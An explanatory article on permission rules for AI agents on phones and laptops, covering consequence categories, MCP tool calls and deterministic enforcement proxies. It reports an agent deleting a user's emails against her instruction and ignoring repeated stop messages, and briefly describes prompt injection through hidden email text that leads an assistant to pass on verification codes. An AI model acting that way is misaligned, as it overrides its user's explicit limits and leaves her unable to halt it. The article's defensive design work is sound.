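# Permission Rules for AI Agents on Personal Devices: From Plain-Language Questions to Enforced Limits

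## What device permissions do, and what changes when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act for a user as well as answer questions. On a phone or laptop, it can send a message, pay for something, delete a file or pass personal data to another company. Permission rules limit which of these actions the agent can take. Phones have applied such rules to apps for years, and designers of agents have borrowed heavily from them, though they suit agents poorly.

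A request as ordinary as "get me to the airport" shows where the trouble starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, scripted a day with a simulated assistant for a study of people who do not work in software. The airport part of the day has six actions:

| Action | Part of the task? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the travel time to the airport | Yes | Reads public information |
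| Book a 6:00 AM ride for $35 | Yes | Spends money |
| Message the user's roommate | Yes | Sends information |
| Add $12 travel insurance | No | Spends money |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | No | Deletes something |
| Read recent bank transactions | No | Reads private data |

Each row is a tool call. A tool is a single operation that an agent can invoke, such as "book ride", and a tool call is one use of it with particular values, such as a ride at six for $35. The bottom three rows are overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user's task required. These actions are plausible, since an assistant might well read bank records to help with a travel budget without being asked.

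The language model in an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a short structured message, which other software carries out. Many agents now use a common format for these messages, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The agent's software asks a server which tools it offers, then calls one by name. An example message on the protocol's blog names a tool called "search" and supplies one value, "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A message booking a ride would have the same structure, with a pickup time and an address as its values. The message has no effect until a program acts on it, so a program can also hold it back.

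MCP does not require anyone to build that program. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and invoke them on its own. It says there "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse a call, but in technical standards "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. It uses "MUST", which marks a requirement, for the metadata fields in each request.

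### Permissions on a phone

A permission lets a program use a resource or perform an operation that the system would otherwise block. Most permission systems are based on least privilege, the principle that a program should get no more access than it needs to do its job.

According to Android's documentation, users of Google's Android up to version 5.1 granted an app its "dangerous" permissions, the higher-risk ones such as reading the calendar, when they installed or updated it. Since version 6.0, apps have had to request these permissions while running, for example at launch or when the user opens a feature that needs the data. For some permissions, Android 10 lets users allow access always, allow it only while the app is in use, or deny it. Users can change their choices later in the settings. The system grants low-risk permissions, such as setting the wallpaper, automatically at installation.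 Android's current developer guide calls these "install-time permissions".

The scheme depends on a stable list of permissions. Android defines which permissions exist and which group each belongs to. Phone makers may add new permissions but may not move an existing one to another group, and a suite of compatibility tests checks the mapping. When a user denies access to the calendar, it is therefore clear what "calendar" covers.

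### Why neither kind fits an agent

Install-time permission assumes that someone can say beforehand what data a program will need. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that often nobody can do this for an agent. The model plans its actions from the request and from what its tools return. Booking a flight might require a name, a date of birth and a credit card, but a badly written or dishonest booking tool might also demand a passport number for a domestic trip. Developers often deal with this uncertainty by giving the agent access to everything, which abandons least privilege from the start.

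Asking at runtime avoids the guesswork but means more questions. A phone app uses only a few protected resources, and the user is usually already using the app when it asks for access. An agent may need many pieces of data and many actions for one errand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a programmer who asks a coding agent to reorganise a login module and gets dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, command and outside request. Participants in Yan's simulated day answered 18 prompts in the version that required approval for everything. People who face that many requests start approving them unread, which is known as consent fatigue. The prompts also take away most of the automation that made the agent attractive.

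The airport errand shows another mismatch that better timing would not fix. The $35 ride and the $12 insurance have the same kind of effect and could go through the same payment tool, so a phone-style permission to use that tool allows both or neither. The user's request distinguishes them, but a list of resources doesn't include that request.

Agents also have nothing like Android's tested list. Yan notes that an agent using MCP can discover new tools while it works, from platform companies or independent developers, and that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description cover everything it does. Someone or something therefore has to classify each new tool.

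The older methods still have some use. Wu and colleagues think install-time permission suits account sign-in, where a user authorises a connection to a service once and the decision is clear when it comes up. The harder problem is controlling what the agent does after it has signed in.

### An instruction is not a limit

Telling an agent what not to do may not stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose website advertises that it "Clears your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). She asked it to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting email anyway. In a screenshot she posted, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at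 6:03. The commands kept running. She could not halt the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it to kill the processes.

The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session fills that space, the software compresses the earlier material, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. Her instruction was part of that earlier material and was lost. This plausibly explains how the deletions began, but it accounts less well for the agent's response to the stop messages, which were new. And when Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta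 AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That reply is weak evidence, though, because a model's account of its own past conduct is also generated text.

After trashing and archiving hundreds of emails, by its own account, the agent wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file: show the plan, get approval, then act. But the memory file is text that the model reads, just as Yue's first message was. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement self-compliance, since only the model that the rule is supposed to restrain applies it. They also list OpenClaw, as of April 2026, among the products with allow and deny lists that ordinary code enforces. The product could therefore enforce a limit, but the agent's rule was not in one of those lists. Even an enforced rule might never have applied if it covered only a tool named "delete email", because the screenshot shows the agent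 working through typed system commands.

No attacker took part in Yue's case. Attackers usually rely on prompt injection, which is outside text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* describes the simplest form, an email containing a passage in white text on a white background. The owner can't see the passage, but the assistant reads it and may act on it, for instance by passing on the verification codes that protect other accounts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, treat this weakness as inherent because instructions and data reach a language model in the same stream of text. The model may therefore follow a stranger's command even when the owner has forbidden the action, whereas a check outside the model does not read that command.

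### From a question to a check

Building such a check for people who do not write code takes four steps:

1. The owner answers a permission question in plain language, such as "May the assistant spend money?"
2. Software sorts tools into consequence categories, which group actions by the kind of effect they have, whatever tool produces it. Yan's study used four: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.
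3. The owner's answer becomes a standing rule for the whole category, with the value allow, ask or never.
4. When the agent issues a tool call, a program between the agent and the tool looks up the category and the rule. It then forwards the call, shows the owner a prompt, or blocks the call.

Suppose the owner has chosen "ask" for money and "never" for deletion. The ride triggers a prompt showing the $35, the insurance triggers a separate prompt, and the timesheet is not deleted. Looking up the travel time falls into none of the four categories, and in Yan's simulated day it ran without a prompt. The check does not depend on the model's memory or the contents of an email, provided that every way of carrying out a restricted action goes through it.

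Part of this chain is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same decision. If a call is labeled "spends money" and the rule for money is "ask", a few lines of code will always return "ask". Yan built a working version as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server and sees every message between them. When several rules match a call, the proxy applies the strictest. When no rule exists, or the label is invalid or uncertain, it prompts the owner. This is a mild form of what security engineers call failing closed, because the action does not go through automatically when there is doubt.

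In Yan's proxy, a language model labels each tool after reading its name, description and input format. To test consistency, Yan picked ten clear tools and ten difficult ones and had the model classify each of them ten times from scratch. The clear tools got the same labels every time. Among the difficult tools, the label for the kind of action varied for five, and the label for data sensitivity varied for four. Because Yan chose the tools for their contrast, these figures are not a general error rate, but they do show that a predictable rule can depend on an unpredictable label. The proxy stores each tool's first label and reuses it, which keeps later decisions consistent. However, two owners with identical answers and identical tools could still get different protection if their first labels differed.

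A person can check the labels instead. Yan did this for the 18 scripted actions in the user study so that no participant's results depended on the classifier. Manual checking is much harder for a catalogue that grows while the agent is working.

Michael and Roesner make a similar distinction in their survey of 21 research proposals. They separate how a user specifies a policy, how the system derives an internal policy from it, and how the system enforces the result. They call enforcement deterministic when it runs without AI. They exclude systems in which a language model writes the enforcement code, because an injected instruction could corrupt the code as it is written. Twelve of the 21 proposals meet their definition. It also includes systems that leave each decision to the user, which stretches the term a little because people do not always answer the same question the same way.

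### What deployed agents use

Products have settled on a few ways to limit what agents can do. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or wide public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let someone configure scope, the limits within which a permission holds, such as particular folders, tools or network addresses. Fifteen used runtime approval, and fourteen accepted written policies. Larger products tended to combine all three. None labelled each source of data as trusted or untrusted, and none had a model compare every action with the user's original request, though researchers favour both ideas.

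The survey uses public documents, so it can miss safeguards that companies do not publish, and it covers mostly coding, computer-use and enterprise products. Someone booking a ride usually cannot judge a raw command in an approval prompt, though a programmer often can. The finding that no product relies on a model to judge actions may also be going out of date. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude and Codex appeared to pass some actions to an automated reviewer. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode instead required approval for every action that a permission covered, with no way to grant approval in advance.

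Wang and colleagues report that five of the fourteen systems with written policies rely on the agent to follow the rules itself, the arrangement that failed Yue, rather than on code to enforce them. These include the plain-language instruction files that users write for Claude Code and Cursor, two coding agents. Developers and administrators, who can write configuration files, produce most of the policies that independent code enforces. The owner of a phone, who has the most at stake and the least training, therefore tends to get the weakest kind of rule. As one remedy, Wang and colleagues propose, but have not built, software that asks the user a few targeted questions before the work begins and turns the answers into rules that code can enforce.

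## Choosing the questions and sorting actions under them

Software that asks the owner for permissions before an agent starts work has to sort everything the agent might do into categories. It can sort actions by resource and ask what the agent may access, such as the owner's location, contacts or files. It can also sort them by consequence and ask what the agent may cause, such as a payment or a deletion.

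Phones mostly group permissions by resource, and Windows has started doing the same for agents. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page for a preview release, describes a settings page for each agent with three choices about files: allow always, ask every time, or never allow. A single choice applies to all six folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos) and covers both reading and writing. An owner who lets an agent sort holiday pictures therefore also lets it overwrite files in Documents.

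Resource categories have an engineering advantage because the operating system already controls folders and the microphone, so it can refuse access without anyone interpreting what a program is trying to do. The categories work less well as questions, because people often can't tell what a category includes.

### What people make of resource categories

The best-known measurement of this problem is dated, since it covers Android 9 and iOS 12. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed 359 people the request dialogs for four permission groups each and asked what an app could do once it had permission. The options included the correct answers and two wrong ones. Only 6.1% of people picked all the correct options and no wrong ones for all four groups.

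That is a strict test, because a single wrong answer out of four fails it. About 90% of Android users knew that access to contacts lets an app read their contacts, but fewer than a quarter knew that it also reveals the email address of their Google account. Errors in the other direction were even more common, and over 60% of respondents thought that some permission allowed more than it did. For example, 37.3% thought that permission to use the camera let an app look through existing photos, which a different permission controls.

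Later studies support the same conclusion using different measures. *An (Un)Necessary Evil* (Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 400 UK adults about the permissions of apps they used at least monthly. The average participant was uncertain about the purpose or relevance of 56% of the requests. The type of resource requested explained little of this uncertainty. Among WhatsApp's users, 91% said they understood why the app requested their contacts, but only 12% of YouTube's users did. One participant complained that "contacts" can mean "a lot of things". The survey recorded what people believed they understood, so it may well understate the confusion.

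Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 19 developers for *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) and found that even some developers were unsure what each permission covered and requested extra ones as a result. Official definitions can also leave out things that people expect them to include. Lin interviewed 24 phone users about app store privacy labels for *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) and found that some data collection surprised them because Android's definitions did not count it.

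A resource group can also grow after the owner has answered. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared successive versions of about 2.2 million Android apps and found that 17% had added a permission inside a group they already used. If the owner has granted one permission in the group, Android 16 grants the new one without a prompt. Android puts reading and sending text messages in the same SMS group, although their effects are very different. An app that reads messages to pick up login codes can therefore gain the ability to send messages without the owner being asked.

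### Dividing by consequence

Agent designers have also sorted actions by their effects. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes sorting the actions of Operator, an early browser-based agent, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Its examples are purchases, emails and deleted calendar events. In *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), Zhang and colleagues held workshops with domain experts to build a taxonomy of the effects that taps and swipes on a phone can have. They found that language models classified the subtler effects unreliably, even when given the taxonomy.

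Yan adapted these ideas to tools, describing each one along three dimensions:

- Action type is the kind of operation involved. Yan's types are reading or searching, creating, changing or managing, deleting, sending, spending, executing commands, operating physical devices, and handling credentials or identity, with a catch-all for the rest. A tool can have several types.
- Data sensitivity records whether the tool handles health, credential or identity, financial, location or personal-communication data.
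- Externality records whether the effect stays within the user's own environment or also reaches other people, money or the physical world.

Keeping the dimensions separate prevents a common mistake. Looking up a bank balance is a read, usually the mildest type of action, but the data is financial. A scheme based only on a list of verbs would allow the lookup because it is a read.

Nobody would want to answer questions about every combination of dimensions, so Yan reduced them to the four categories that the owner sees. Spending and sending combine an action type with externality. Deleting depends on action type alone, and accessing private information depends on data sensitivity. The last category is therefore effectively a question about resources, and its boundaries are unclear in the same way. In Yan's scripted day, reading the user's private messages counts as accessing private information,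 but searching the inbox for trip confirmations falls into no category, even though an inbox contains private messages.

Consequence categories probably match how people think about an assistant better than categories like "contacts" or "storage", but the evidence is thin. Yan asked participants to rate how clearly they understood what each decision allowed, which is a much easier test to pass than the quiz Shen and colleagues gave.

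### What each answer commits the owner to

In Yan's interface, the three answers were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never", with none selected by default. They differ more in how much the user decides ahead of time than in how cautious they are.

Choosing "Allow" also approves actions the owner has not seen. Someone who allows spending to get the airport ride also approves the insurance and a $25 lounge pass that comes up in the evening. "Never" is just as binding. It stops the agent from deleting the old work timesheet, but also from removing a duplicate itinerary, which was part of the job. In Yan's study, "Never" lasted for the rest of the session, whereas in Microsoft's version it is a saved setting that the owner can change.

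"Ask" prevents the agent from acting without the owner's approval but leaves the decision for later. Any protection it gives depends on how the owner answers then, possibly while boarding a plane. Yan therefore argues that an interface should not present "Ask" as a neutral middle option, and should show roughly how often the owner would have to decide.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a screen, uses a different set of levels. The user has to take over for a few actions, such as the last step of changing a password. Others, including deletions, messages and financial transactions, need confirmation each time. An explicit instruction in the original request is enough for milder actions, such as uploading or moving files. This last level depends on what the user asked for, which Yan's rules ignore. The takeover level might also be a useful fourth answer for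 owners, since "I'll do that part myself" is a more natural reply about passwords than "ask" or "never". But OpenAI offers much of this as text for the agent's instructions, so a developer would still have to build the enforcement.

#### Few questions or many

Each extra question takes effort to answer before the agent has done anything useful. Yan used only four categories for that reason, and Michael and Roesner found that keeping user effort low was one of four recurring concerns in the research proposals and commercial agents they examined.

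There is some evidence that a few answers can cover many decisions. Vishal, Chakraborty and Kumar (2025), in *PerManOnt*, analysed a real dataset of phone users' privacy behaviour and found that about four preferences per user could express 90% of it. But a preference in their system can combine a group of apps, a set of permissions and a situation such as being at work, so it can be far more specific than an answer to "may it spend money?" The four preferences can also differ from user to user. And because the result describes behaviour already recorded, it does not show that four fixed questions would have drawn out the same preferences in advance.

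More questions may be useful because people do not feel the same way about everything in a broad category. In Yan's experiment with 113 people, those who set rules gave different answers to two examples from the same category in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those cases ended up as "ask". A question that is too broad may therefore save a minute during setup but lead to many prompts later.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners cared whether an action could be undone, as well as about its scope, its risk and the task at hand. None of Yan's four questions covers undoing, so it might help to split deletion into "things I can get back" and "things I can't". That would add one question, and I expect the split to settle more cases than a fifth category of action would.

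### Four unclear cases

In Yan's scheme, replying to a dinner invitation counts as sending because the host, an outside party, receives the reply, whereas correcting the time of an existing calendar event belongs to no category and runs without a prompt. OpenAI reaches the same result for the RSVP with broader wording, requiring confirmation for anything that represents the user to a third party. That wording is arguably better because an RSVP commits the owner's time as well as sending a message.

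A free trial that later bills is harder to classify. It costs nothing at sign-up, so a check for payments would miss it. The charge comes weeks later without another tool call, so a permission check could stop it only at sign-up. Spending therefore has to include agreeing to pay in the future. OpenAI's list includes financial transactions and, separately, subscribing to notifications, but a trial doesn't clearly fit either category. The guide might still cover it, because it treats typing financial details into a form as transmitting sensitive data, but that rule wouldn't apply if the card is already on file.

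Archiving an email removes it from the inbox but keeps it, while deleting it eventually destroys it. Moving it to the trash falls somewhere between. Yan classifies moving a promotional email to Trash as deletion, along with permanently erasing a timesheet. OpenAI requires confirmation for deleting data but lets an explicit request cover moving files, and putting a file in the trash is mechanically a move.

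Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, had language models label tools as destructive or not, then had two people label a sample. The people were sure about 56 tools and agreed with the models on 51 of them. In each of the other five, the models had called an action destructive that the people judged reversible or harmless. Asking about "anything you couldn't get back" would match the human judgement better than asking about "deleting", although the answer would then depend on how long the trash keeps deleted items.

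Sending a friend a photo counts as sending, but it may also reveal a location, because phone cameras can store coordinates in the image file and a street sign may be in view. Yan classifies location as sensitive data, so two categories apply, and the owner may have allowed one and forbidden the other. A resource rule can also fail here, because an agent without access to the phone's location sensor could still read the coordinates from a picture.

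### Making the edges visible

Allowing an action to have more than one label resolves some of these cases. The photo is then both a message and a disclosure of location, and the stricter of the owner's two answers applies. However, the agent will interrupt the owner and refuse actions more often. For example, if an owner has said "never" to sharing private information, the agent might refuse to send any holiday pictures.

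Examples beside the question help with cases that a designer can foresee. Borderline examples are the most useful, because people already know that buying a lounge pass counts as spending. A question about money could mention free trials, and one about sending could mention RSVPs. Yan's preparatory questions show how to choose a revealing pair. One concerns "a small, necessary fee (under $40)" for something the user arranged, and the other concerns an optional extra that the user never requested. Someone who wants the two treated differently learns, before answering, that a single "allow" will cover both. Yan also proposes previewing which actions would trigger a prompt, but has not tested whether previews change what people choose.

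Actions that the examples don't cover need a default, and the owner should know what it is. Five of the 18 actions in Yan's scripted day matched no category and ran automatically. An owner who answered "never" to all four questions might reasonably think the agent could no longer change anything, but it would still edit the calendar. Yan's working proxy would instead prompt the owner about unmatched actions. MCP's default is also cautious, at least in principle. Yao and colleagues explain that a tool counts as destructive if its developer has supplied no safety labels. A cautious default suits an agent that keeps discovering new tools, but it produces many prompts if most tools arrive unlabelled.

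### Can a model sort the tools?

Most tools arrive with little usable labelling. MCP lets a developer attach four yes-or-no hints, which indicate whether a tool is read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected these hints for 98,291 tools in July 2026. The "destructive" hint was present on 65.8% of them, but it is meaningless for a tool that only reads, and just 12.9% of the tools had one that applied. One publisher accounted for 45% of the tools, and 47.2% of the rest had no hints at all. Even a complete set of hints would leave most of the owner's questions unanswered, because none covers spending, sending or private data.

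Yan therefore tested whether a language model could do the sorting. Yan selected 120 of 538 tools collected from 36 MCP servers, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each tool from its name, description and input format. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two dimensions on measures where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People can therefore apply these categories consistently when they have written definitions.

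Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the model's instructions, froze the instructions, and tested the model on the other 100. The model's full set of action labels matched the human set for 69.0% of the tools. When only the main action had to match, agreement was 90.0%. Agreement was 77.8% for data sensitivity and 86.9% for externality.

The gap between 69 and 90 reflects the 21 tools, out of 100, for which the model identified the main action but missed or added another one. This gap matters because the remedy of giving each action several labels relies on secondary labels, where the model was weakest.

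Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools:

| Method | How it works | All action labels match | Main action matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the name, description and input format against the definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keyword matching | Looks for action words in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad access levels | Assigns read, write or admin access, then expands that into action labels | 16.7% | 75.8% |
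| Nearest text | Copies the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The comparison slightly favors the language model because it includes the 20 tools used to refine the model's instructions. Even so, the model's lead on complete label sets is large. Keyword matching comes within 12 points of the model on the main action and has the advantage of giving the same answer every time.

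Agreement rates do not show how often a rule would fail, so Yan simulated an owner who had answered "never" for each type of action in turn. With the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Yan then sent cases to the user when the model rated its own confidence below 0.6. The share of tools that should have been stopped but could run without review fell to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

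The improvement was small because only three of the 120 tools had confidence scores below the threshold, and the other errors came with high confidence. In the repeated runs described earlier, five of the ten difficult tools received different externality labels from one run to the next, in addition to the changes in action type and data sensitivity. Tools with unstable labels tended to get lower confidence scores, but not always low enough to trigger a question.

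Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own, which seems right. Everyday errors might be rarer than Yan measured, because the test set favoured hard cases and the collection contained more developer and database tools than most owners would use. But Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, and a developer who wanted a tool to escape a rule could write a deliberately misleading description.

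### What a description leaves out

Tool descriptions can be wrong without anyone intending it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools written in Python with their code and found that 9.93% did not match. They used a language model for the comparison, and a manual check of 400 of its results found 13 mistakes. A further 11.3% of the tools had no description.

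Many of the mismatches would do little harm to a permission rule. The most common kind, 35.4% of the total, was a description that overstated what the tool could do, which usually leads to a failed task or a label that is too strict. The dangerous mismatches are the roughly one in four whose main fault was an undeclared side effect, and some of the broken promises. One tool offered to convert a "local PDF file" to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. A classifier reading that description would have no reason to label the tool as sending, so an owner's "never" would not stop the upload. Another tool's description said it would get the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately.

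An accurate description does not solve the problem either, because it covers everything a tool can do, while each call does something specific. Yan's model is not given the values in a call, so its labels describe what a tool can do in general. Yao and colleagues explicitly make the same choice, counting a tool as destructive if any call to it could do serious harm.

A single label may not fit every call to a tool. In Yan's scripted day, the assistant adds a trip to the user's own calendar, which falls into no category, and sends a colleague a meeting invitation, which counts as sending. Both actions could go through one "create event" tool, with the guest field empty in the first call and filled in for the second. If the tool is labeled "send", the owner gets a prompt for every private appointment, but without that label, invitations go out unchecked.

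The problem is worse for more general tools. A tool that runs typed commands can list a folder or erase it. An agent that operates a screen, as in OpenAI's guide, uses actions such as "click" and "type". A click can buy a ticket, post a photo or close a window, so an owner couldn't tell from any label for "click" what the action would do.

The remedy is to examine the call as well as the tool, which Yan lists as future work. Ordinary code can easily check whether the guest field is empty, who the recipient is or whether an amount exceeds $40. It cannot detect the street sign in a photo, and it will miss the price of a free trial after the first month if that price appears only on the web page where the agent found the offer.

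## Turning answers into rules that a program can decide

A standing rule pairs its decision (allow, ask or never) with conditions on things that code can look up, such as the category label, the recipient or the price. Suppose an owner answers "Ask me first" to "May the assistant spend money?" In pseudocode, that answer becomes one rule:

```
rule "spending"
    when  the call's categories include SPENDING
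    then  ASK
```

A narrower permission only needs more conditions:

```
rule "transit tickets"
    when  the call's categories include SPENDING
    and   the seller is a public transport company
    and   the price is at most €5
    then  ALLOW
```

The program that applies the rules is also short:

```
to decide a call:
    find every rule whose conditions all hold
    if there are none, return the DEFAULT
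    if they agree, return their decision
    otherwise, SETTLE the conflict
```

A designer has to choose what DEFAULT and SETTLE mean, because the owner's answers don't determine it. This choice can change the outcome as much as the answers do.

OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a similar format, in which each rule has a pattern to match and a decision. The rule's author can add examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. This can catch a mistake in the pattern before the agent acts. The borderline examples shown beside a permission question could be used as tests in the same way.

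A condition can also fail because information is missing. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, separates two kinds of rule for this reason. A forbidding rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds. "Never pay more than €5" and "pay only if the price is €5 or less" mean the same thing in conversation. But if a call contains no price, as with a free trial, the first rule lets it through and the second stops it. Claude Code has the same gap as the first rule, because users can forbid a particular value in a call, but according to its developer, Anthropic, such a rule never matches if the model leaves that value out.

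The *NOMOS* system accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If an injected instruction makes the agent state that the user has approved a transfer, the statement has no effect on the check.

### When no rule matches

Blocking is the safest default when no rule covers a tool call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) use it in *Progent*, a rule language for agents, where the software returns an error with an instruction to try other tools or values. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that by default blocks any tool its policy does not list. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, also deny a call when the rule engine crashes or times out. Blocking by default also stops legitimate work until someone writes the missing rule. A company has administrators who can write it, but the owner of a phone may only see that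 a task failed.

Asking the owner lets the task continue but takes their attention, especially at first, when they have few rules and most calls match none of them.

Letting unmatched calls run causes the owner no trouble until one of them does harm, so it makes most sense where nearly everything without a rule is harmless. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) takes this approach for agents that work through web pages, because most parts of a page are headings, logos and menus. The agent can see any part that has no permission attached. If the site's owner redesigns the page, though, private information may end up in a part that the software no longer recognises, where the agent can see it.

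A designer can also mix defaults. Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, while other commands can trigger a prompt. A personal assistant that did the same would need exceptions for reads such as the bank lookup.

### How ConLeash compares calls

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, which is designed to fix a weakness in "Always allow" buttons. When a user approves a file-search tool for a sales folder, the approval usually attaches to the tool's name, so the agent can later search the whole home directory without asking. ConLeash sits between the agent's software and the MCP servers and compares what each tool call would do with what the user has already approved.

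It first reduces the call to four parts:

- The input location is where the data comes from.
- The output location is where the data goes.
- The sensitivity label marks the data as sensitive or not.
- The effects are what the call does: read, write, delete, execute a command or start a program.

Locations come from a short list. On the user's computer they are an exact file, its parent folder, or anywhere on the machine. Beyond that are the internal network, the external network, and the agent's context, which is the text the model is currently working with. A call to read `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux keeps protected password data, becomes:

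φ = ⟨anywhere on the computer, agent's context, sensitive, {read}⟩

An approved rule covers a new call when every part of the call falls within the matching part of the rule. Li and colleagues write this as φ ⊑ φ′, where φ is the call and φ′ is the boundary in the rule:

φ ⊑ φ′ exactly when input ⊑ input′, output ⊑ output′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

For locations, ⊑ means "is inside". An exact file is inside its parent folder, which is inside the computer. The internal network counts as inside the external one, and the agent's context is separate from the files and the networks. For effects, ⊑ means "is a subset of", so permission to read and write covers a call that only reads. Sensitivity works the same way, so permission for non-sensitive data doesn't cover a call that includes sensitive data. A rule covers a call only if every part of the call is within the rule's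 limits.

#### The file-reading example

Li and colleagues illustrate the decision with three rules:

| Rule | Decision | From | To | Data | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | Parent folder | Agent's context | Not sensitive | Read |
| 2 | Allow | Anywhere on the computer | Agent's context | Not sensitive | Read, write |
| 3 | Never | Anywhere on the computer | External network | Sensitive | Write |

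Suppose the agent tries to read one ordinary file in the approved folder. The call is ⟨exact file, agent's context, not sensitive, {read}⟩. Rules 1 and 2 both cover it. Rule 3 does not, partly because the data goes to the agent's context, not the external network.

ConLeash then selects the closest rules, which are the covering rules with no narrower covering rule inside them. Rule 1 falls entirely within rule 2, so only rule 1 counts, and the call runs. Rule 2 also allows the call, but the call would run even if rule 2 were set to "never".

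No rule covers the request for `/etc/shadow`, however, so ConLeash asks the user. The file's data is sensitive, so rules 1 and 2 don't apply, and rule 3 doesn't either because the request sends nothing to the external network.

ConLeash also asks when the closest rules disagree. For example, one rule might allow reading and writing in a folder, while another forbids reading anywhere on the computer. The first has the narrower location and the second has the narrower set of effects, so neither falls within the other. A request to read a file in the folder matches both, and ConLeash has no basis for choosing between them.

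ConLeash can turn the user's answer into a new rule and offers several scopes for it, such as this file, this folder or the wider project. If a user chooses "Always allow" for reading `main.py` and then `utils.py`, one rule for reading files in the folder that contains them can replace the two separate rules. A rule can also include a path pattern, because "parent folder" is only a type of location. Without the pattern, permission to read `/project/src` might also allow access to `/project/secrets`.

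The comparison is deterministic, but a language model translates each call into the four parts. If the model labels the second of two similar calls more strictly than the first, the user gets a needless prompt. ConLeash may also allow a call it should have stopped if the model misses that a file is sensitive. Li and colleagues therefore say their guarantees apply to the labels, not to what the call actually does.

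### When two rules disagree

Suppose an owner has told the assistant "never spend money" and "allow transit tickets up to €5", and the agent tries to buy a €3 ticket. Both rules match. The result depends on how the program settles the conflict, and it changes again if the broad rule is "ask before spending":

| How the program settles it | "Never" plus the ticket rule | "Ask" plus the ticket rule |
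|---|---|---|
| The strictest decision wins | Blocked | Prompt |
| "Never" comes first, then "allow", then "ask" | Blocked | Runs |
| The most specific rule wins | Runs | Runs |
| The first match in a written list wins | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |

Claude Code and Codex both let the strictest decision win. In Anthropic's example, a rule against all commands for Amazon's cloud service also blocks a harmless listing command that the user has explicitly allowed. Docker uses the order in the second row for its agents, so users who want a prompt have to narrow or remove an "allow" rule. ConLeash follows the third row for ordinary rules, but its four parts don't include a price, so it couldn't express the ticket rule. *MetaPermit* (2026) uses a written list, in which a rule about suspicious payment details applies only if none of the three earlier rules has decided the matter.

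Even one product can use two orders of precedence. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, an administrator's prohibition is absolute in the permission rules. In the sandbox, a separate layer that restricts which files commands can reach, permission to read a file overrides a prohibition on reading it.

Letting the specific rule win is closer to how people talk. Someone who says "never spend money" and then mentions cheap transit tickets almost certainly means the tickets as an exception. But the order matters. If the owner allowed tickets in March and said "never spend money" in June after a shocking bill, the new rule was probably meant to cancel the old one, but a program that compares only specificity will keep buying tickets.

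The strictest-wins method makes a cheaper mistake in this case, since missing a €3 ticket is usually better than making an unwanted purchase. Its drawback is that an owner can't add an exception later without editing the prohibition:

```
rule "spending"
    when  the call's categories include SPENDING
    and not (the seller is a public transport company
             and the price is at most €5)
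    then  NEVER
```

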